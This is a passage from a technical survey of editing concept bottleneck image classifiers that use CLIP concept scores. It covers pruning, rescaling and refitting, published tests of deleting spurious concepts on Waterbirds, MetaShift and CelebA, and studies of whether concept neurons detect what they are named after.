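Pruning alone failed in the example because the scores were all far above zero, and real CLIP scores are also far above zero. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine between an image and a concept typically varies between about 0.1 and 0.3 for a given data set and concept. Cosines are commonly multiplied by 100, which makes this range 10 to 30. On this scale, *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports averages between 12.7 and 15.6 for the names of bird parts on CUB photographs.

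A raw CLIP score is therefore mostly a constant, and it helps to split the contribution in two:

$$w\,s(x) = w\,\mu + w\,\big(s(x) - \mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the concept's average score. Only the second part depends on what is in the picture. The first part adds the same amount to every image, and deletion removes it along with the rest. With an average score of 15, pruning a weight of just 0.1 lowers the class by 1.5 points on an average image, whatever the image shows. If the model turns evidence into probabilities with an ordinary softmax, this divides the odds of that class against any other by about 4.5.

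Rescaling compensates for this loss when all the concepts have similar average scores. In the example, if every concept has an average score of 15, the class gets $15 \times 1.0$ points on average before the edit, $15 \times 0.4$ after pruning, and $15 \times 1.0$ again after rescaling.

Another remedy, which follows from the algebra, is to prune the weight and add $w\mu$ to the class's constant. With an average beach score of 15, this adds 9 points. The two gulls then get 15.4 and the sparrow 14.2, so all three predictions are right, though by smaller margins than with rescaling. The weights of "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" stay the same. Rescaling needs only the weights, but this remedy also needs the concept's average score, which the user must either have on record or compute from some images.

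Label-free CBM avoids the problem because its standardised scores average zero over the training set. The $w\mu$ term is therefore zero, and deleting a concept leaves the average evidence for each class unchanged. Deletion still changes the evidence for individual images. If "beach" has a positive weight for "waterbird", deleting it reduces the evidence for that class in pictures with a beach and increases it in pictures without one, because their below-average beach score no longer counts against the class.

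The zero average holds only for the mix of images in the training set. In Waterbirds, 26% of the training images have a water background, compared with half of the test images. A "water" score that perfectly recorded the background would, after standardisation, be 1.69 on water and −0.59 on land. Deleting a weight of 0.6 would take 1.02 points of waterbird evidence from each image on water and add 0.35 to each image on land. On the test set, the average loss would be 0.33 points.

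Bénard and colleagues use a different zero point, rescaling each concept's scores so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They also replace each weight in the final layer with a curve that maps the concept's score to evidence for a class, shifted so that a score of 0 adds no evidence. Removing the "beach" curve would therefore have the same effect as giving every image the lowest beach score in the training set. If higher beach scores add evidence for a class, this lowers the evidence for that class on nearly every image.

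### Zeroing the score of one image

The product $w\,s$ of a concept's weight and score is zero if either is zero. Setting the "beach" score to zero for every image therefore has the same effect as setting the "beach" weight to zero for every class. Setting the score to zero for only one image is a local intervention.

In an ImageNet example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a Label-free CBM classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, partly because the "a hat" neuron had a score of 2.70. Setting this score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". On the standardised scale, 0 is the average score across images, so the edit replaced a wrong score with a neutral one. In a model that uses raw CLIP scores, the same edit would give the final layer a value well below any it received in training.

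### Shifting a weight by a chosen amount

Oikarinen and colleagues also edit the final layer, but to fix a particular mistake rather than delete a concept. They look for a misclassified image with a clear label and correct concept scores. They then choose a concept that scores high in that image and matters for the true class but not for the predicted one. For an image of a hamper that the model classified as a shopping basket, the five highest-scoring concepts all had to do with baskets, rope or netting. They chose "made of rope or string" because hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets.

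They add an amount $\Delta w$ to this concept's weight for the true class and subtract the same amount from its weight for the predicted class. If the predicted class leads by $\Delta a$ and the concept score is $s$, the edit moves the comparison by $2\,\Delta w\,s$. To put the true class ahead by a margin $m$, they set

$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + m}{2s},$$

with $m$ usually between 0.2 and 2. If the wrong class leads by 1.0, the concept score is 2.5 and the margin is 0.5, then $\Delta w = 1.5/5 = 0.3$. The new weights apply to all later images, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise checking each edit on validation images.

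This formula is a poor fit for a spurious concept. Suppose a gull in a forest has a "forest" score of 1.5, and the model scores "landbird" 1.0 higher than "waterbird". The weight of "forest" is 0.2 for "landbird" and zero for "waterbird". With a margin of 0.5, the formula gives $\Delta w = 0.5$. The landbird weight drops to −0.3 and the waterbird weight rises to 0.5, so forests now count as evidence for waterbirds. This happens because the size of the shift depends only on the mistake being corrected, so it can push a weight past zero. Someone who wants the model to ignore forests should set both weights to zero, even if this gull stays misclassified.

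### Why a zero doesn't delete a concept in LaBo

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) trains a matrix of raw weights for LaBo and passes it through a softmax to get the weights the model uses. Setting a raw weight to zero does not delete the concept, because the softmax turns zero into $e^0 = 1$ before dividing by the total.

In the waterbird example, the raw weights 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of 6, 3 and 1, which give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Changing the raw weight of "beach" from 1.79 to 0 makes the exponentials 1, 3 and 1, so "beach" still has a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.

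The effect of setting a raw weight to zero also depends on an arbitrary offset. Subtracting 2 from all three raw weights doesn't change the model, because a softmax depends only on the differences between them. But "beach" now has a raw weight of −0.21, so setting it to zero to delete the concept raises its final weight from 0.60 to 0.65, and the model relies more on beaches.

To delete a concept from a LaBo model, the user has to remove it from the softmax, which is the same as setting its raw weight to minus infinity. The remaining exponentials are 3 and 1, so "hooked beak" gets 0.75 and "webbed feet" gets 0.25, the same as with prune-and-rescale. The two methods always agree for LaBo because its weights are positive and add up to one. LaBo therefore rescales automatically for every class at once.

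This arithmetic follows the text of *Language in a Bottle*, where the softmax runs over the concepts. The paper's printed formula sums over the classes instead, so each concept's weights would add up to one across the classes. Removing "beach" would then leave the other concepts' weights unchanged. Setting its raw weight to zero for every class would also remove its effect on the prediction, because it would add the same amount to every class's score. Anyone editing a LaBo model should check which version the code uses.

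### Dropping the concept and refitting

The edits so far don't change the relative sizes of a class's other weights, except the one that a shift targets. If "hooked beak" counted three times as much as "webbed feet" before "beach" was pruned, it still does afterwards. A refit can change these ratios because it retrains the final layer on the same images without the deleted concept. Each remaining weight can grow, shrink or change sign, depending on what reduces the training error. Concepts that are good substitutes for the deleted one tend to gain weight, and these may well be other background concepts.

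In a CBM trained on human concept labels, full retraining can change the concept scores too, because the concept neurons share a network and training one affects the features that the others use. Full retraining is slow, so *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) estimates the result using influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how a fitted model would change if part of its training data or training objective were missing.

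The idea is that training ends near a point where the slope of the total error is zero. Removing the error terms of the deleted concepts makes the slope nonzero again, and its size and direction indicate where retraining would lead. Hu and colleagues take one step that way, first for the concept network $g$ and then for the final layer $f$:

$$\bar{g} = \hat{g} - H_g^{-1} \sum_{j \notin M} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_g L_C^{j}\big(\hat{g}(x_i), c_i\big),$$

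$$\bar{f} = \hat{f} - H_f^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_f L_Y\big(\hat{f}(\bar{g}(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

Hats mark the trained parts, and bars mark the edited ones. $M$ is the set of deleted concepts, $L_C^j$ is the error on concept $j$ given the human labels $c_i$, and $L_Y$ is the error on the class $y_i$. $\nabla$ denotes the slope, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes. If the error were quadratic, one such step would give exactly the retrained model.

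The retrained network has fewer outputs than the original, so the formulas can't compare the two directly. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the deleted outputs but fix them at zero, and they prove that with a linear final layer this gives the same predictions as removing them. The Hessian of a deep network is also huge and may have no usable inverse, so they replace it with an approximation called EK-FAC and add a small damping term to keep the inverse stable.

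Hu and colleagues compared the edited models with fully retrained ones on knee x-rays, CUB and CelebA. They removed one randomly chosen concept from the x-ray model and ten from the CUB model. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | F1, retrained | F1, edited | Minutes to retrain | Minutes to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays | 0.845 | 0.840 | 258.84 | 2.36 |
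| CUB | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87.21 | 0.59 |
| CelebA | 0.378 | 0.376 | 355.85 | 2.48 |

The edit takes less than 1% of the time that retraining does, and the resulting F1 score is at most 0.005 lower. EK-FAC helps keep this difference small; without it, the F1 score on CUB was 0.758. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and adds a dataset of about 1,000 skin images. The gap was larger on this dataset, where the retrained model scored 0.770 and the edited one 0.761.

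These gaps look larger when compared with the effect of the deletion itself. When Hu and colleagues removed the ten most influential concepts from the CUB model, F1 fell by a little over 0.025, and the edited and retrained models differed in F1 by up to 0.005. The approximation may therefore miss up to a fifth of the change it is meant to reproduce. Two models with similar F1 scores may also use different concepts or make different mistakes.

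Lin and colleagues also tested whether errors build up over repeated edits. They corrupted 10% of the concepts in CUB and removed them over ten rounds, each time editing the model from the previous round. The edited model stayed behind the retrained one by a roughly constant amount. In a separate test, the gap widened slightly as they removed more concepts, up to 20.

The method is less useful for language-generated CBMs. In LaBo and the CLIP version of Post-hoc CBM, the concept scores come from fixed text vectors, so there is no concept network to retrain. In a Label-free CBM, each concept neuron has its own weights on top of a frozen backbone, so after one is deleted, the others don't need to change and only the final layer needs to be refit. Oikarinen and colleagues report that, with the backbone and CLIP outputs already saved, training both the concept neurons and the final layer takes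 under four hours, even on ImageNet. The second formula would also need some adjustment for a sparse final layer, because it assumes a smooth error function and the penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero has a kink at zero.

For a spurious concept, the bigger problem is that the retrained model may be a poor target to approximate. Hu and colleagues treat that model as the ground truth, and they name spurious concepts as one reason to remove a concept. But retraining uses the same images and class labels. On Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds would still be on water, so a model retrained without "beach" could reduce its training error by giving more weight to "lake" or "harbor". A perfect approximation of the retrained model would copy that shift. Pruning doesn't use the training images, so it can't make "lake" more important relative to "hooked beak".

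## Does deletion on its own make the classifier more reliable?

Published tests of deletion without retraining have had conflicting results. In 2022, pruning a spurious concept from a Post-hoc CBM raised its accuracy on images where the spurious link no longer held. In a 2026 ICLR study, deleting spurious concepts from the same kind of model lowered its worst-group accuracy, to almost zero in one case. The tests edited and scored the models differently, which probably explains much of the conflict.

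### When the experimenters know the spurious concept

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ten scenarios from MetaShift. In each one, a Post-hoc CBM with the ready-made bank of 170 visual concepts learned to tell five classes apart, such as beach, computer, motorcycle, stove and table. Every training image of one class also contained the same unrelated thing. For example, all the training images of tables included a dog, while the test images showed tables with a cat. The experimenters knew which concept to prune, and they pruned it only for the affected class.

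For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on images from the test setting, which a user often doesn't have. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten scenarios.

| Edit | Post-hoc CBM | PCBM-h (with residual path) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Prune | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Prune and rescale | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tune on the test setting | 85.9% | 86.1% |

In the plain Post-hoc CBM, pruning and rescaling raised accuracy almost half as much as fine-tuning did, without new images. Pruning alone gained much less, and even that gain looks fragile in the results for individual scenarios. Most scenarios had 50 test images of the affected class, so a single image changes accuracy by two percentage points. Pruning raised accuracy in five scenarios, lowered it in three and left two unchanged, for a net gain of ten images out of about 475. Seven of those ten came from the scenario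 in which all the training images of cars also showed cats. The individual results average 67.7% after pruning, slightly below the 68.6% in the summary. Pruning with rescaling had a net gain of 46 images and didn't lower accuracy in any scenario.

The gains were smaller in the PCBM-h, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected, since pruning leaves its residual path unchanged.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, got a clear improvement without rescaling. They used Waterbirds-100, a harsher version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on the matching background. Their CBM gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of a written list. The autoencoder is a network that re-expresses CLIP's features as a large set of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. The method then names each unit after the common English word whose CLIP vector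 is closest to it.

For Waterbirds-100, Rao and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class and sorted the concepts by hand into bird concepts and others. For landbirds, the bird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow", and the others were "forest" and "clic". For waterbirds, the bird concepts were "gull" and "ducks", and the others were "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They then deleted the other concepts and, as a check, deleted the bird concepts instead.

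| Test images | Before | Bird concepts only | Other concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

Deleting the non-bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 71.3% and lowered accuracy by about two points on each group seen in training. The reverse edit shows that the deleted concepts mostly carried information about the background. They can't have carried only that information, though, because a classifier that used only the background would have got every mismatched bird wrong.

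This is good evidence that deletion alone can work, but the conditions were favourable because Rao and colleagues knew that the background was the spurious attribute when they sorted the concepts. They also report a single result for each edit, with no measure of how much results varied across training runs.

### When users choose the concepts

Someone who inspects a real model usually doesn't know in advance what is wrong with it. To see whether people could find the problem from the concept names, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers. Each worked through nine MetaShift scenarios, for 270 edits in all. The models in these scenarios used CLIP to score words from ConceptNet.

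For each scenario, the volunteers saw the five classes, the name of the class that needed attention, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. They did not see any images from the test setting or learn what the spurious correlation was. Their task was to remove concepts that might hinder generalisation, such as ones that seemed completely unrelated to the class. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

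On average, participants pruned 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the participants' choices with random pruning, which removed the same number of concepts from the same ten, and with greedy pruning, which at each step removed the concept whose deletion most improved test accuracy.

| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class, Post-hoc CBM | Accuracy on the affected class, PCBM-h |
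|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| User pruning | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tune on the test setting | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Removing concepts at random slightly reduced accuracy, so the users' gains came from their choice of which concepts to remove. All 30 users improved average accuracy across the nine scenarios, and 26 improved accuracy in at least six. Only eight improved it in all nine, so one user's edit can still make a model worse.

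The gain depended heavily on the scenario. For keyboards that had always appeared with a cat, the plain model's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7%. For televisions that had always appeared with a fireplace, it rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%, while fine-tuning reached 88.0%. Pruning any of the top ten concepts could do little in the television scenario, since even greedy pruning reached only 48.3%.

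Deletion raised the plain model's accuracy over all five classes from 80.3% to 82.2% on average. The affected class makes up a fifth of the test images, so its gain of 9.9 points accounts for 2.0 points overall, which is about the whole rise. The other four classes therefore lost almost nothing, so the gain did not come simply from the edited model predicting the affected class more often.

The residual path mattered less in this study than in the test with a known concept. The gain was 9.4 points in the PCBM-h and 9.9 in the plain model, possibly because the CLIP concepts captured more of what the classifier needed, leaving the residual path less to learn. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the plain model and the original network was about 18 points with the bank of 170 concepts and about 10 with CLIP concepts.

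### When the concept is deleted for every class

Enouen and Galhotra (ICLR 2026) tested deletion as a baseline for CBDebug, their method of retraining after a deletion. This section uses only their results from before retraining. They trained a Post-hoc CBM on each data set with three random seeds. They scored the concepts with CLIP, except on the skin images, where they used a medical counterpart of CLIP. Six computer science graduate students then marked spurious concepts, with two students working on each trained model.

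The students saw all the concepts the model used and knew that the experimenters had added some potentially spurious ones. They gave each concept a single mark for the whole task, so if a student marked "beach" as spurious, Enouen and Galhotra deleted it for both waterbirds and landbirds. In a separate run, GPT-3.5 made the choices instead.

The table gives the means, with the standard deviation across six sessions for the students' choices and across three training runs for GPT-3.5's choices and the unedited models.

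| Data set and chooser | Average accuracy before | After | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, students | 63.5 ± 1.3 | 61.2 ± 18.8 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 13.9 ± 15.8 |
| Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | 63.5 ± 1.3 | 64.6 ± 20.7 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 2.5 ± 1.1 |
| MetaShift, students | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 4.8 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| MetaShift, GPT-3.5 | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 4.6 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 79.6 ± 12.7 |
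| CelebA, GPT-3.5 | 76.2 ± 0.8 | 19.9 ± 9.1 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

Worst-group accuracy fell on average in every row, but the spread is very large. For the students' choices on Waterbirds, the standard deviation of 15.8 is larger than the mean of 13.9. Since accuracy can't be negative, at least one of the six sessions must have ended at about 29% or higher, above the original average of 25.8%. With only six sessions, the mean has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 12-point fall is less than two standard errors. The fall on MetaShift is about equally uncertain. The fall to 2.5% under GPT-3.5's choices is much clearer, because the standard deviation there is only 1.1.

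The unedited Waterbirds model was also weak. It classified only a quarter of its worst group correctly, while random guessing would get half right and the ordinary network that Roder and Schweighofer trained reached 74.9%.

Deletion worked slightly better in PIP-Net, a classifier whose concepts are typical image patches instead of phrases. The same six students marked patches that didn't focus on the object. Worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 55.0% on MetaShift, though both gains are about the size of the spread.

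### Why the results disagree

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that their two models gave different results because they used different numbers of concepts. Their Post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30, while PIP-Net used 100 to 200. A model with few concepts may rely on the strongest shortcut and ignore useful concepts, so it has little to base its predictions on once the shortcut is deleted. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it by varying the number of concepts.

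Deletion can help even when a model has few concepts. The model from Rao and colleagues had five per class and improved after losing half of them. The quality of the remaining concepts probably matters more than their number. "Gull" and "ducks" were enough to recognise most waterbirds, whereas phrases such as "olive crown" describe details that CLIP may score poorly.

If the hypothesis holds in other models, it conflicts with a common aim of CBM design, which is to use few concepts. Fewer concepts are easier to check, but they leave fewer substitutes when a user deletes some. Bénard and colleagues cite a Post-hoc CBM with about 50 nonzero weights per class on CIFAR-10, which they consider hardly explainable. They also cite a recommendation to use around five.

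Another likely cause is the constant part of the CLIP scores, which deletion removes along with the part that depends on the image. If $\mu$ is the average score, and the deleted weights add up to $W_1$ for one class and $W_2$ for the other, the deletion shifts the balance on an average image by

$$\mu\,(W_1 - W_2)$$

in favour of the second class. Enouen and Galhotra describe their deletion only as removing concepts, for example by setting their weights to zero, and don't mention rescaling or any other correction for this shift.

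They don't discuss this explanation, but several of their results fit it:

- On CelebA, average accuracy fell to 19.9%. A two-class model that had merely lost information and had to guess would get about half the images right. Scoring far below that requires a systematic push towards the wrong class. Most faces in CelebA have dark hair, so a model that called nearly everyone blond would score about this badly.
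- On Waterbirds, GPT-3.5's choices left average accuracy almost unchanged at 64.6% but with a spread of 20.7 points, while worst-group accuracy was close to zero in all three runs. About 77% of the training birds are landbirds. If the test set has a similar mix, a model that called every bird a landbird would score about 77% on average, and one that called every bird a waterbird would score about 23%. Both would score zero on the worst group. Models that lean towards one class or the other, depending on the run, would produce this pattern.
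- On the ISIC skin images, deletion did no harm on average. Enouen and Galhotra measured AUROC there, which is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. It went from 39.3% to 41.7%, with a spread of 16.9 points after the deletion. Adding the same amount to the evidence for every image doesn't change their ranking, so a constant shift can't lower this measure.

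This evidence is indirect. The Waterbirds result could also mean that the edited model relied more on a remaining background concept, and the ISIC result comes from only three training runs with a different backbone. A direct test would be to repeat the deletions with each class's constant adjusted, or to count how often the model predicts each class before and after the edit. Counting needs no labels, so a user can do it on any set of typical images.

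The same reasoning may explain why Rao and colleagues didn't need to rescale after deletion. A sparse autoencoder's units are exactly zero when inactive, and most are inactive for any given image. If the "beach" unit is inactive for a gull in a forest, deleting it doesn't change the evidence for that image.

The measures of success also differ. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured accuracy on the one class whose images had changed, and edited only that class's weights. An edit that makes the model predict one class more often can raise that class's accuracy, and even the average, while lowering worst-group accuracy. In an invented case, four equally large groups all start at 70% accuracy. If an edit raises the two landbird groups to 95% and lowers the two waterbird groups to 50%, average accuracy rises to 72.5% and landbird accuracy rises by 25 points, but worst-group accuracy falls by 20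 points.

Finally, the two MetaShift tests are very different. Enouen and Galhotra asked the model to tell cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious attribute. The unedited model's worst-group accuracy was already 84.5%, so deletion could improve it only a little but could lower it a lot. In the scenarios that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built, accuracy on the affected class started at 62% to 66%.

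### Who decides which concepts are spurious

Users agreed much less about text concepts than about image patches. Enouen and Galhotra found that two students who marked the image patches of the same PIP-Net agreed 97.9% of the time on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. For the text concepts of the Post-hoc CBM, agreement was 51.4% and 44.8%. Enouen and Galhotra don't give the formula, but if these figures are the share of concepts that both students marked the same way, agreement on the text concepts was about what coin flips would produce.

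One reason may be that a patch shows the user which part of the image the model responds to, while a word can fit both the object and its surroundings. The list for Waterbirds included "blueness" and "greenness". Blueness could be the colour of a jay or of the sea, and a user can't tell from the name alone which one the concept neuron detects. Variation in the students' choices and differences between training runs probably both contributed to the large spread in the results.

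Users' choices can be useful even when agreement is low. The 30 volunteers in the 2022 study also disagreed with one another, yet each improved the models on average. But the volunteers saw only ten concepts at a time and knew which class to think about, whereas the students had to judge all the concepts for the whole task.

A language model can give the same answer every time, but it needs a definition. Enouen and Galhotra's prompt to GPT-3.5 gave two criteria for a spurious concept:

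- It is not "a physical or anatomical attribute of the object itself".
- It may correlate with the label because of bias in the data set, as background scenery and co-occurring objects do, but has no causal relation to the object's identity.

GPT-3.5 received each concept's name and a one-line description of the task, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds. It had to label the concept "spurious" or "not spurious" and give a brief reason.

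The criteria suit Waterbirds well, because a lake is not part of a duck. They work less well for CelebA, where the task is to tell people with blond hair from people with dark hair. The unedited model's top concepts included "male face" for dark hair and "female face" for blond hair. A face is a physical attribute of a person, so these concepts meet the first criterion only if the object is taken to be the hair, not the person. They meet the second criterion either way, but it is unclear from the prompt whether meeting one is enough.

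GPT-3.5 marked more concepts as spurious than the students did on average. This may have contributed to the collapse on Waterbirds, since each deletion removes evidence and can bias the model further towards one class. On MetaShift, GPT-3.5's choices did somewhat less harm than the students', but the difference is well within the spread. A newer model might apply the definition more sensibly, but it still couldn't tell from the name alone whether "blueness" refers to feathers or sea.

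Even a careful judge can't give one right answer for a concept that is spurious for only some classes. One task in the 2022 user study had the classes beach, car, airplane, bed and bird. Sand is essential to a beach but incidental to a bird. If a user deletes "sand" for every class, the model loses good evidence for beaches. Deleting it only for "bird" leaves it as evidence for "beach", so the model may label a photograph of a gull on the shore as a beach.

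Enouen and Galhotra give each concept a single mark, which can't represent this difference, and they list this as a limitation. The limitation matters little with two classes and one shared background problem, as in Waterbirds, but it matters more in a model with hundreds of classes that share one list of concepts.

### Edits with other aims, and models without a test

The best-known edits of a CBM whose concepts all came from a language model corrected ordinary mistakes rather than deleting anything spurious. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues corrected five such mistakes by shifting weights in their Label-free CBM for ImageNet. In one edit, they used the concept "a green color" to change a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper".

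The five edits changed ten of the model's 4.5 million weights and raised validation accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. They corrected 38 predictions and made 17 others wrong, a net gain of 21 images out of 50,000. The edits affected only ten classes, which have 500 validation images in total, so accuracy on those classes rose by 4.2 points. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because Oikarinen and colleagues report the edits they found to be beneficial and measured the benefit on the validation images.

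These edits show that a person can improve a large classifier by changing a few readable weights, but they don't test whether deletion makes a model more reliable when backgrounds change. Deleting a spurious concept could even lower the score on validation images that resemble the training images.

Deletion has also changed a text classifier's predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that uses named concepts to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Its developers deleted the concept "overpriced", reasoning that people and places differ in what counts as too expensive. The model's predictions for 2,726 test reviews then changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) strongly implied that something was overpriced.

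So the deletion mostly affected the intended reviews. The other 564 reviews may have contained complaints about price that the judging model missed, or the "overpriced" neuron may have responded to something else in them. The developers don't say whether the new predictions were more accurate. A diner who complains about the price may well have disliked the meal, in which case the original prediction was right. Here deletion enforced a decision about what should count in a review, which is a different aim from removing a misleading correlation.

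There may be no deletion test for LaBo. Enouen and Galhotra list earlier studies of concept removal but include none on LaBo, and Rao and colleagues, who compare their model's accuracy with LaBo's, tried deletion only on their own model. When a user removes a concept properly, LaBo's softmax automatically rescales the remaining weights, so LaBo should avoid the constant shift that may have hurt the Post-hoc CBM. This prediction follows from the arithmetic, which doesn't show whether LaBo's remaining phrases would be good enough to recognise the birds.

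## Do concept neurons detect the concepts they are named after?

In CBMs whose concepts a language model wrote, neurons often detect the concepts they are named after only loosely. A concept score can depend more on the object's class than on whether the named concept is visible. Deleting the "beach" neuron can therefore remove information about birds while leaving other neurons that respond to beaches.

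### What the training signal guarantees

The developer names a concept neuron, but CLIP determines what the neuron responds to. LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly, so its "beach" neuron detects beaches as well as CLIP does. In a Label-free CBM, the neuron is trained to reproduce those scores. It may avoid some of CLIP's random errors, because a weighted sum of backbone features can't copy all of them. But if CLIP gives images of gulls a high "beach" score even when there is no beach, training pushes the neuron to do the same.

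The accuracy filter doesn't catch this, because it also compares the neuron with CLIP rather than with the picture. A neuron can pass with a similarity as low as 0.45, at which it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's cubed scores ($0.45^2 \approx 0.20$). It can therefore add its own mistakes to CLIP's.

Oikarinen and colleagues list four kinds of error in their ImageNet model. One is a wrong concept score, such as the high "a hat" score for an image of a strainer. They have no easy way to fix the neuron that produces a wrong score, because the network that feeds it is mostly a black box.

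### CLIP scores for concepts that aren't visible

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. They chose pairs of classes and, for each pair, a concept that belongs to only one of the classes. For example, herring gulls have black wingtips and worm-eating warblers don't. They compared three sets of images: gulls with visible wingtips, gulls without visible wingtips, and warblers.

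They did this for ten such combinations on CUB, ten on ImageNet and nine on MonumAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles. MonumAI's concepts were elements such as pointed arches. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the images without the concept scored higher than the images of the same class with it, so guessing would give 50%.

| Data set | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
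|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

On CUB, the average score was 0.03 points lower when the concept was visible, but 2.88 points lower when the bird belonged to the other species. The second comparison used only images where the concept wasn't visible, so the gap must come from the class or something that goes with it. On ImageNet, the class made a difference of 4.36 points and visibility made a difference of 0.17. CLIP's "black wingtips" score is therefore closer to a score for "the kind of bird that has black wingtips".

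Kazmierczak and colleagues also measured how well the raw score separates images that contain the concept from images of the same class that don't. The AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.485 on CUB, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.550 on MonumAI. They propose a correction, CHILI, intended to keep only the part of the score that comes from the concept's location in the image.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP. A photograph that doesn't show a bird's wingtips is often a close-up, and Kazmierczak and colleagues note that close-ups raise the scores. On CUB, they also used an object detector, Grounding DINO, to decide where a concept was visible, and it probably made some mistakes. Detector errors can't fully explain the result, though, because it was similar on ImageNet, where the labels came from existing part annotations.

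This test covered only parts and markings of objects, so it doesn't show how well CLIP detects scenery. CLIP probably detects a beach that fills half the picture better than it detects a wingtip. But deleting the scenery concepts from a Waterbirds model leaves concepts like "webbed feet", the kind CLIP detected poorly in this test. If the "webbed feet" score follows how strongly CLIP recognizes a waterbird in the whole picture, it may also rise when the picture contains water. CLIP's low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds showed that how it recognizes waterbirds depends on the background.

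### What people saw in the images

Developers of language-generated CBMs asked people to check concept neurons from the start. Yang and colleagues defined two measures for LaBo in 2022. Both show a rater ten images and a phrase such as "black and white markings", and count the images in which the rater finds something that fits the phrase:

- Factuality uses ten images of the class that the phrase is supposed to describe, so it tests whether the phrase is true of the class.
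- Groundability uses the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase, so it tests whether CLIP's scores match what people see.

Three raters judged each of the five phrases to which LaBo gave the largest weights for a class, for 20 classes from each of 11 data sets. The evaluation also covered two altered versions of LaBo. One picked its phrases at random, and the other started training from random weights instead of weights that favoured the phrases GPT-3 wrote for the class.

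| Version | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Phrases picked at random | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| Random starting weights | 14.1% | 20.2% |

Raters accepted only one or two of the ten images that CLIP ranked highest. LaBo's method of choosing phrases made this worse, with groundability on CUB at 15.6% under the full method and 23.1% with randomly picked phrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that their selection favours more specific and varied phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. So a phrase can separate the classes in the training images well even when CLIP's scores for it barely reflect its meaning.

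Some of the low ratings had other causes. Raters marked about 5% of the phrases as not visual, 8% as nonsensical and 10% as containing words they didn't know. The tiny images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were also hard to judge. The test is four years old and used GPT-3's phrases, so its percentages are weak evidence about a bottleneck built today.

Oikarinen and colleagues got a more favourable result for Label-free CBM. For each of the 4,505 neurons in their ImageNet model, they showed three raters the ten validation images that scored highest on that neuron. The raters said how far they agreed that the concept name matched the images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.91, and 76.4% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Neurons in the ordinary backbone, which an automatic method had named, averaged 3.65.

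Four of the paper's authors then rated a sample without knowing which model each neuron came from. They rated the Label-free neurons 3.66 on average, below the crowd's 3.93 for the same sample. They rated the ordinary neurons lower, at 3.30.

The two evaluations can't be compared directly. LaBo's raters judged each image separately, against phrases cut from GPT-3's sentences. The Label-free raters gave one overall rating to ten images, against short phrases that had passed five filters.

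More importantly for deletion, the Label-free test covers only the ten highest-scoring images out of 50,000. A "hat" neuron's top ten images can all show hats even if the neuron also gives a strainer a high score. Deleting the neuron changes the evidence for all 50,000 images, including those where it responds to something else. The top ten images may also fit more than one name. If a "beach" neuron's top ten all show gulls on beaches, a rater would agree with either "beach" or "gull" as its name.

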